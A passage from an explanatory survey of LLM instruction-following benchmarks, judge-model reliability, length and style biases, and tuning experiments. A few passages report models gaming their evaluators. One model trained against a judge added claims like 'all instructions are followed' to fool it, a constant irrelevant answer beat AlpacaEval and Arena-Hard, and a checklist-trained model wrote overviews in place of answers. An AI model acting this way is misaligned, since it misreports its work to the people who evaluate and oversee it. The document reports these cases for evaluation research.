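| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

The system-prompt cases have the longest rubrics, with almost ten items on average, which could explain some of the lower scores. Rubric length can't explain the results for conversations, which have fewer items than the single requests (6.1 against 7.4). Models seem worse at applying instructions from earlier turns, although the writers may also have found harder prompts in that category.

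LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* page covers only two models, and the higher score is 85.0%, for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Top scores are lower on a newer test from Surge AI, the company that supplied AdvancedIF's prompts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which has 75 prompts and 1,559 rubric items. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 40.4% of prompts fully satisfied, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Because each prompt has about 21 items, a model that met each item independently 96% of the time would score about the same.

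Judge errors compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails one satisfied item in 50, about a third of perfect answers would fail when each is checked on 21 items. A test that requires every item to be met therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a test that reports the share of items met.

### Agreement with human experts

To check GPT-4 as a judge, Jiang and colleagues asked three experts whether the answers in 100 cases met every constraint. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time when the prompt showed how constraints had been added to the request, and 79% when it didn't. When they instead used a standard prompt for overall quality and counted scores above five out of ten as passes, agreement fell to 67%. A pleasant, well-informed answer can score well overall and still ignore a constraint, and judges of overall quality also tend to favour long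 answers.

The experts agreed with one another only 85% of the time, but GPT-4's 88% doesn't make it more reliable than an expert, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with. The sample is also small, so the 88% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the questions themselves, since the experts also answered them differently.

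InFoBench's results are similar. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of three experts on 89% of questions, compared with 84% for the majority verdict of three crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19 and the experts cost $1,416. The experts also agreed with each other more when they answered specific yes-or-no questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 with these questions, compared with 0.28 when they rated whole answers from 1 to 5 and Qin and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons between models.

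AdvancedIF's judge looks weaker, although the figures are not directly comparable. AdvancedIF reports an F1 score of 0.723 for o3-mini against expert labels, and 0.515 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and its maximum is 1. When the researchers trained a model to earn good verdicts from a judge, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into passing them. A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may therefore be unreliable on answers from a model trained against it.

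### Difficult cases

Average agreement can be high because many constraints are easy to check. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined the difficult ones. The researchers took requests and rubrics from InFoBench, ComplexBench, AdvancedIF and three other tests, and collected answers from open models. Four judge models first scored each rubric as a whole, and the researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining items one at a time, giving reasons. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the rest, and the 1,452 items on which they agreed became the hard set.

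GPT-4o, which is often used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied items, so guessing scores 50%. AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, reached 87.2% and 70.2%.

Even the easy set contains only items that judges had disputed, so these figures do not mean that GPT-4o is close to guessing in normal use. Other scores partly reflect how Pan and colleagues chose and labelled the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 55.7% on the hard set, but it was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined that set. The highest score, 84.8%, went to o3, which had helped decide the correct answers. People who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85% of them. GPT-4o had no part in choosing or labelling the cases, so its result is more reliable evidence that a widely used judge can fail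 badly on difficult items.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges do better with one item at a time. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it judged items separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole rubric at once, giving reasons in both cases. The true gap is probably smaller, because GPT-4.1 was another of the four original judges, and the easy set consists of items that those judges disagreed on when scoring whole rubrics and agreed on when judging separately. Qwen2.5-32B, which was not one of the four, still gained 7.5 points from separate judging. Writing out reasons before the verdict added another seven to nine points for both models. Both methods take more computation. Separate judging needs a call to the judge for every item, whereas FollowBench gets all its verdicts from a single call.

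### The same answers under different judges

Accurate judges may still differ in strictness. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same answers from 14 models to 1,471 tasks. Each model's share of fully satisfied tasks varied by 5.0 to 8.7 percentage points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The variation between judges averaged 7.1 points, far more than the 1.8-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, on the same tasks.

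The judges nevertheless ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97 between their rankings. They agreed less on individual items than the raw figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items that went to a judge, but about 90% of those items pass under any judge, so the two would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

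κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two judges κ is 0.64, and for the other pairs it is 0.57 and 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. Xu and colleagues think that individual errors average out over thousands of items, which would explain the stable rankings. They also checked whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-OSS 120B scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored those of Qwen3.5 4B, an unrelated model, 3.9 points higher, so it seems to be lenient towards weaker models in general.

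The differences can be much larger when the judging is less careful. On CFBench, a Chinese benchmark of constraint following, Pan and colleagues had three judges score one small model's answers. When the judges checked a whole rubric at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When they checked each item separately and gave reasons, the gap between the highest and lowest judge narrowed from 25 points to 12. Rerunning the same judge changes scores much less, by at most 2% in the ComplexBench runs mentioned earlier. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the judge and its prompt are the same.

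### Counting and tone

Earlier judges were poor at checks that code does well. In ComplexBench, 17% of the questions concern features such as length or keywords, and on these GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.4% when Wen and colleagues had the judge only pick out the relevant passage, such as the summary after a list of reviews, and left the counting to a program. The program still needs the judge for that first step because code alone cannot easily tell where the summary begins.

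Newer judges are not always bad at counting. Pan and colleagues broke down the accuracy of four judges on their disputed items:

| Type of item | GPT-4o | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limits | 68.7% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 78.6% |
| Order of elements | 61.3% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 80.0% |
| Format and structure | 66.8% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 75.9% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 79.4% |
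| Role or persona | 72.0% | 77.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| All items | 71.2% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o is the only judge that does worse on quantity limits than on items overall. The reasoning models o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b do well on them, probably because they can write out a count before deciding. Checking a word limit with code still takes less compute and gives the same result every time, so there is little reason to use a judge for it.

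A program can look for exclamation marks, but it can't check tone, audience or a character's voice. One of AdvancedIF's rubric items, for example, is whether an answer sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old. Judges are only moderately accurate on constraints like these, and better models may not solve the problem entirely, because people also disagree about what the constraints mean. Qin and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that has to be "helpful" to hotel guests.

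More precise wording can remove some of the doubt. Surge AI's writers grade a sample answer themselves, compare their verdict with the judge's, and rewrite any item that turns out to be ambiguous. One item required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for containing the words "his heart". The writers changed the item to specify poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. The judge then agreed with the writers about the original poem and about a version they had edited to break the rule.

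## Tests of overall helpfulness: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and human votes

An answer can meet every constraint on a list and still be worse than one that misses a few. Preference tests therefore compare whole answers. A person or a judge model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. If one answer always comes from the same reference model, the score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. A model as good as the reference scores 50%.

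When many models are compared with one another instead of with a single reference, each model gets a rating. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to fit these ratings to the votes. It uses the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model, but scores each model rather than each answer.

### Four tests and their names

| Test | Requests | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | 1 to 10, or a choice between two answers |
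| Chatbot Arena | whatever visitors type | the visitors | rating |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate over GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate over an older GPT-4 |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both tests named in its title. One MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors give their own request to two anonymous models and vote before the site reveals the models' names. Arena reports more than 82 million votes so far.

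AlpacaEval's requests resemble those that people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better of the two, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They sorted 200,000 Arena requests by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo score each one for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew 500 from those with high scores.

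The makers of these tests describe them differently. AlpacaEval's makers call it "An Automatic Evaluator for Instruction-following Language Models" and say it tests how well models follow "general user instructions". Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) also classes it as an evaluation of instruction following. Zheng and colleagues designed MT-Bench to test both conversation and instruction following, while Li and colleagues present Arena-Hard as an estimate of human preference. In all four tests, however, the judge has much the same task of giving an opinion of the whole answer.

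### The case for one overall verdict

Zheng and colleagues noticed that users strongly preferred tuned chatbots to their base models, even though the two scored almost the same on multiple-choice exams. When asked for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, the base model LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a tuned version, explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. A person sees the difference at once, without a list of criteria. Arena's voters have the further advantage of knowing what the requests meant, because they wrote them, while OpenAI's labellers had to guess.

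The makers of the automatic tests also cite how often the judge model agrees with people. On MT-Bench answers, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when both picked a winner, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, while random guessing would give 33%. Agreement was about 70% for models of similar strength and nearly 100% for models of very different strength, so the judge is least reliable in the comparisons that developers care about most.

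Automatic tests agree with human votes more closely on rankings of models than on single verdicts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Arena's, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues report 0.986 for Arena-Hard against Arena votes on hard requests, after correcting both for style. The correlations depend on which models are ranked. Li and colleagues found only 0.92 for AlpacaEval on 20 leading models, which are harder to put in order. A run costs under $10 on AlpacaEval and about $20 on Arena-Hard.

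These results are good evidence that the automatic tests predict human votes, but weaker evidence about instruction following, because the requests contain few explicit constraints. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study from Meta and New York University, found that only three of AlpacaEval's 805 requests state a length limit. A model that ignored all three would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of its win rate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, and Stanford CRFM argues for rating such qualities separately and on an absolute scale.

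### Length, formatting and order

Judge models tend to favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 8.7%, but this tested only repetition, and extra detail sways judges more easily. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time on AlpacaEval. When they told it to be concise, its answers won 22.9% of the time. Some of the detailed answers may really have been more useful, but the 41-point swing from changing the prompt is larger than most gaps between models.

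People also tend to prefer longer answers. The length-constraint study used about 3,000 pairs of answers that human volunteers had ranked and that differed by at least ten words. The longer answer won in 64% of them. Because of this preference, AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first. They began to do so when they saw how far models could exploit length on the leaderboard.

Their correction is a regression, which predicts the judge's choice from three things:

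P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + request term)

The model term is the tested model's strength relative to the reference, and the request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the size of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less as the difference grows. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate the result if both models had written equally long answers. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The length-controlled win rate is now AlpacaEval's default score. Length instructions can still affect it. The length-constraint study moved one small model's score between 23%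 and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

Arena's version, style control, adds the differences between two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, reports that length had about eight times the effect of any formatting feature. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more accurate, so the correction may remove some credit for accuracy along with length.

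Arena-Hard uses the same method. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control. Asking it for more formatting hardly changed the uncontrolled score and lowered the controlled score by seven points. Either the extra formatting made the content worse and the judge's preference for formatting offset this in the uncontrolled score, or the correction subtracts too much.

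Style can also account for part of the apparent gains from tuning. Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Tuning on the full collection, which has 77 times as much text, raised it only to 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the small set raised the score by two points and the full one by 12. The researchers concluded that a little data can teach "a style preferred by GPT-4". Some of the MT-Bench gain must also come from the model learning to answer the question at all.

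The order of the answers also affects the judge's verdict. Given two very similar answers, GPT-4 picked the same one in both orders only 65% of the time. When its choice changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. This bias is easier to fix. Zheng and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. Arena-Hard also uses both orders.

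### Limits that models ignored

The length-constraint study took 802 AlpacaEval requests and added an instruction to answer within a given number of words. Each limit was tight, set at the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to the original request. The study also changed the rule for winning so that an answer even one word over the limit loses automatically. The judge compares the rest on quality without seeing the limit.

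| Model (2024) | Ordinary AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Answers over the stated limit | Win rate with the limit enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 55.0% | 49.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 10.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 7.0% | 22.5% |

The two win rates use different reference answers, so only the order of the models is comparable. Llama 3 70B moves from fourth place to first. Tight limits alone don't explain GPT-4 Turbo's failures, because the two Llama models faced the same limits. With no limit in the request, 77.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 88.6% of the smaller Llama's would have been too long. Stating the limit cut these shares to 49.3% and 7.0%, so the instruction had a much larger effect on the weaker model.

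The researchers then tried to fix the problem in training. They tuned Llama 2 70B with SFT and DPO on ordinary preference pairs, and it exceeded the limits 65.8% of the time, slightly more than the base model. For a second version, they added copies of the pairs with a length limit in the request. When the preferred answer was the longer one, some copies set a limit that it exceeded, so the shorter answer became the preferred one. This version exceeded the limits only 7.1% of the time. The two versions differed much less on ordinary AlpacaEval, with length-controlled win rates of 13.1% and 15.4%.

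These models are now old, but the problem persisted a year later. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that many models could keep to moderate lengths, while most struggled with very short or very long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently met a requirement of 8,192 words.

### Gaming the rankings

Judge models can also be deliberately manipulated. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, found that one constant answer, irrelevant to every request but designed to mislead the judge, had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Length control made the cheating more effective, raising the AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9%, because the answer was short. Simpler constant answers, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Preference tests are therefore better than IFEval at rejecting ordinary nonsense like "AAA",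 but a high win rate means little unless someone has looked at the answers. The researchers called for defences against cheating.

Human votes avoid this attack, since a person would notice that the answer was irrelevant, but developers can still gain an unfair advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. The study also estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that training on even a limited amount of this data could more than double a model's score on Arena-Hard.

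### Preference tests in 2026

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several responses to these problems. Since September 2025, models that first appeared anonymously have carried a "preliminary" tag until they collect enough votes after their public release. Filters remove repeated requests, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat, because in August 2025 Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where style has different effects.

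In March 2026 Arena also began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and it has counted those votes since May. They involve longer and harder requests, and more instruction following. They also brought two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena corrects for both with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for style.

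A separate leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes. One of its signals, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Since September it has covered every turn that Arena can assess, so models also get credit for needing no correction. This signal is closer to instruction following than a vote between two answers is.

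AlpacaEval has had less attention. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, its official leaderboard dates from December 2024 and includes none of the leading models released in 2026.

### A constructed example: three answers, three orders

Suppose a user asks for a text message inviting a neighbour, Rosa, to dinner on Friday, in at most 20 words, with no commas and in a warm tone. The request and the three answers are invented:

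- Answer A: "Dinner will be served."
- Answer B: "Rosa, come to dinner on Friday! I would love to see you."
- Answer C: "Hi Rosa, I would love to have you over for dinner on Friday. Come whenever suits you, bring nothing but yourself, and tell me if there is anything you cannot eat."

IFEval's code would check only the word limit and the commas. The rubric has five questions, each about a single aspect, as *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* recommends. Partial satisfaction counts as a no, as in the judge prompt from *UNSPECIFIC* (2026). The last row assumes that readers would prefer C to B and B to A.

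| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 words | yes (4) | yes (12) | no (31) |
| No commas | yes | no | no |
| Invites Rosa to dinner | no | yes | yes |
| Names Friday | no | yes | yes |
| Sounds warm | no | yes | yes |
| **IFEval, strict, constraints met** | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Rubric, questions satisfied** | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Preference, comparisons won** | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

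The ranking is A, B, C by IFEval; B, C, A by the rubric; and C, B, A by preference. If each test required full compliance, only A would pass IFEval and none would pass the rubric.

The rubric's order also depends on how finely its author divides the request. Merging the questions about the invitation and the day would leave A and C tied on two out of four. The length-constraint study's rule gives yet another order, B, A, C, because C loses both its comparisons for being over the limit and B beats A on quality.

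## Training experiments: one model scored on several tests

When two finished models differ on a test, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from instruction tuning, because the models usually also differ in size and original training. A training experiment starts from one model, changes part of its training and runs the same tests on every version. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does this with Qwen2.5-7B on IFEval, FollowBench, InFoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which together cover all three ways of scoring.

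The researchers started from both the base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned. A base model still has to learn to reply to a request at all, whereas further training of a tuned model mostly changes how it replies. For all their own training, the researchers used requests from WildChat, after removing conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns.

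### Tuning the base model

The first and last columns of scores compare the base model with Alibaba's version. The two columns between them show how the researchers' own training affected the base model.

| Test | Base | SFT on WildChat | Checklist training | Alibaba's instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 30.5 | 33.5 | 35.9 | 72.5 |
| FollowBench, hard rate | 38.8 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 71.4 |
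| InFoBench, questions satisfied | 74.8 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 8.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 33.5 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 9.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 36.2 |

Alibaba's version beats the base model on every test, by 42 points on IFEval but only three on InFoBench. The scoring rules explain some of this contrast, since InFoBench scores each question separately, while the IFEval and FollowBench scores in the table require an answer to meet every constraint. They can't explain all of it, because FollowBench's soft rate also scores each constraint separately, and it rose by 26 points, from 56.8% to 82.6%. On InFoBench's Hard Set, the base model scored slightly higher than the tuned one, at 77.4% against 76.0%. This is strange for a model with no instruction tuning, and it suggests that InFoBench is a poor test of the difference between the two.

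SFT on WildChat has the most contradictory results across tests. On InFoBench it raised the base model's score above that of Alibaba's version, and on FollowBench it closed about half the gap between the two. On IFEval it closed only 7% of the gap, and on Arena-Hard it cut the base model's score by more than half.

The fall on Arena-Hard probably comes from the way the researchers did SFT, not from poor example answers. When they trained the instruct version to imitate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, its Arena-Hard score also fell, from 51.3 to 32.6. Shorter answers are an unlikely cause, even though judges tend to mark them down. In both experiments the ordinary AlpacaEval score rose a little while the length-controlled score fell, which suggests the answers had become longer.

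### A tenth of the data

The amount of training data can also have opposite effects on different tests. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, looked for small subsets of two public datasets that would tune a base model better than the whole set. They measured how hard an answer is for a model to produce by comparing its perplexity with and without the request (perplexity is high when the model gives a text a low probability):

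Difficulty = perplexity of the answer given the request / perplexity of the answer alone

To score a training example, they placed it as a demonstration before five related examples and measured how much their difficulty fell. They then kept the best-scoring tenth of the data, skipping examples that closely resembled ones already chosen.

A judge model compared answers from models trained on the chosen tenth of the data with answers from models trained on all of it. A score of 1 means wins equaled losses, and a score of 1.2 means wins outnumbered losses by 20% of the requests.

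| Model and dataset | Judge's score for the tenth | IFEval, all data | IFEval, chosen tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.22 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 1.17 | about 53 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.26 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 1.31 | 50.9 | 48.4 |

Models trained on the smaller set won every judged comparison but always had a lower average across IFEval's four scores. The pattern was the same for four competing selection methods. MT-Bench results were in line with the judge's, with gains of 0.4 to 0.6 points out of ten.

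Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on the scale of the data than on its quality. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every model trained for three passes over its data, so the full-data models also had about ten times as many training steps. Training on the chosen tenth for ten times as long would separate the two explanations. The result also depends on the judge's instructions, which covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. None of these is the same as keeping to a word limit.

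### "Instruction following" without instructions

Even less training can get a base model to answer requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen answers, and trained models on the answers alone, a method they call response tuning. This shows a model what answers look like, but not which request each answer belongs to.

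They then compared each model with one that had trained on the full LIMA pairs, using AlpacaEval's judge and length correction.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% |
| School maths problems only | 23.7% |
| Poems only | 22.9% |
| Python code only | 16.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% |
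| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

Models trained only on poems or maths problems wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game. The three rules in the last row adjust the base model's word probabilities as it writes. They make the answer steadily more likely to end, penalise words already used, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, such as "I" and the hash sign.

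Hewitt and colleagues suspected that base models already connect requests with suitable answers but assign those answers too low a probability to produce them. To check, they measured how often a model gave a request's own answer a higher probability than an answer to a different request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the LIMA-tuned model 77.4%. This fits OpenAI's earlier view that tuning mostly unlocks abilities the model already has.

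The claim in the paper's title rests entirely on AlpacaEval, whose requests contain few explicit constraints. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between following and not following an instruction, and take a win rate above about 10% as a sign of reasonable answers. Their results are good evidence that a base model needs very little training to answer a request instead of continuing it. They provide almost no evidence about explicit constraints, though some details suggest that the models would have trouble following them. The maths-tuned model usually ended its answers, whatever the topic, with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. An answer with that ending would fail any IFEval prompt that requires a specific closing phrase. The rule against repeating words would also make it harder to meet a requirement to use a keyword five times.

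An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried response tuning on newer models and added human raters. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on LIMA, the raters called 82% of comparisons a tie, preferred the model trained on full pairs in 13%, and preferred the one trained on answers alone in 5%. Where full pairs won, the researchers found that the winning answers often had a format better suited to the instruction. Pairing requests with answers may therefore matter most for the part of instruction following that IFEval checks and AlpacaEval mostly leaves out. Testing both kinds of model on IFEval would be an easy way to find out.

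### The prompt given to a base model

Any comparison that starts from a base model depends on how the researchers prompted that model. Tuned models take their input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A base model has usually had no training with these markers, so some of its failures may come from the unfamiliar format if the researchers use the template. If they give it only the bare request, it may write more requests instead of answering. A few worked examples in the prompt help, as they did for GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparison with InstructGPT.

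The checklist researchers don't report which format they gave the base model, so we can't tell how much of the 42-point gap on IFEval comes from this effect. Hewitt and colleagues also put their base models inside a chat template, which may have lowered the 2.4% win rate. They found that response tuning doesn't depend on the meaning of the template's markers. When they replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B", its win rate was 41.8% instead of 43.3%.

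Base models also trail tuned models partly because they don't stop when they should. Removing the rule that makes an ending more likely lowered the three-rule model's win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%. On IFEval, a base model that answers well but keeps writing will break word limits and closing-phrase constraints, so some of its improvement after tuning may come from learning to stop.

The template matters much less once a model has trained with it. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned one base model with five different templates, and its average score across their tests ranged only from 51.6 to 53.0. Comparisons between two tuned versions of a model are therefore easier to trust than comparisons with its base model.

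### Training a tuned model further

The second half of the checklist study avoids the template problem because it starts from Alibaba's instruct version. The researchers sampled two answers to each request, used a scoring method to mark one as better, kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest difference, and trained the model on them with DPO. Two of the scoring methods were the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. In July 2025, Skywork ranked fourth on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models predict people's preferences.

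| Test | Instruct version | SFT on a larger model's answers | DPO, Skywork | DPO, ArmoRM | DPO, checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 72.5 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, prompt-level loose | 75.0 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| FollowBench, hard rate | 71.4 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 73.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 32.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
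| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.1 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Training with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points, or five after controlling for length. On IFEval, it lowered strict accuracy by 4.5 points and raised loose accuracy by 0.8. Both IFEval scores come from the same answers, but the loose score also counts answers that pass only after a clean-up such as removing the first line. The number of these answers rose from about 14 of 541 before the training to about 42 after it. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to add introductions, closing remarks or bold text. A judge of overall quality may like these additions, and many users wouldn't mind them, but they break constraints such as "use no more than 100 words" or "end with this sentence".

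Additions of this kind can't explain the results on FollowBench, where the Skywork-trained model improved from 60.0% to 62.7% on format constraints but fell from 60.0% to 52.8% on content constraints, which limit what an answer may cover. It also lost 3.4 points on situation constraints. The study's overall FollowBench figures equal the average of four categories (content, situation, style and format), so the pattern-copying items described earlier don't affect any of the study's FollowBench gains or losses.

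InFoBench and FollowBench give conflicting results for Skywork, although both use a judge to check separate requirements. FollowBench's all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the conflict, because its soft rate also fell, from 82.6% to 79.4%. Evidently, results can conflict between tests with the same kind of scoring as well as between tests with different kinds.

A much larger model also did better on a preference test but worse on a constraint test after further tuning. Nvidia made a version of Nemotron by further tuning Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. When Lambert and colleagues tested both models, Nemotron scored 66.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 33.4 for the original, but 79.9 on loose IFEval, compared with 88.0. An extra first or last line can't explain the lower IFEval score, because loose scoring allows for it.

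### Checklists as the reward

The last column of the table shows the researchers' proposed method. They wrote a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each request, much like an InFoBench rubric, instead of asking for one overall score. To find good questions, they had four small models answer the request and then asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the ways an answer could fail. The same model gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. This produced checklists for 130,000 requests.

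During training, the 72-billion-parameter model acted as judge and scored the answer from 0 to 100 on each question. Where a short program could check the requirement exactly, they averaged its verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's score. The overall score is a weighted average:

Checklist score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of question i and sᵢ is the answer's score on it. One request in the study is for a sentence with the word "dense". The two questions on its checklist are whether the word appears (weight 100) and whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). An answer that scored 100 on the first and 40 on the second would get (100 × 100 + 75 × 40) / 175, or about 74.

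In early runs, the model sometimes learned to satisfy the checklist by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added the same item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

The study's main claim is that checklist training was the only method that raised the score on all five tests. On IFEval, this depends on the loose score, because prompt-level strict accuracy rose by only one prompt, from 72.5% to 72.6%. The gains on the other constraint tests are clearer, at about four points on FollowBench and six on InFoBench. The largest gain on FollowBench was in content constraints, from 60.0% to 66.4%, the same category in which Skywork lowered scores most. The researchers suggest that checklists make the model attend to the whole request.

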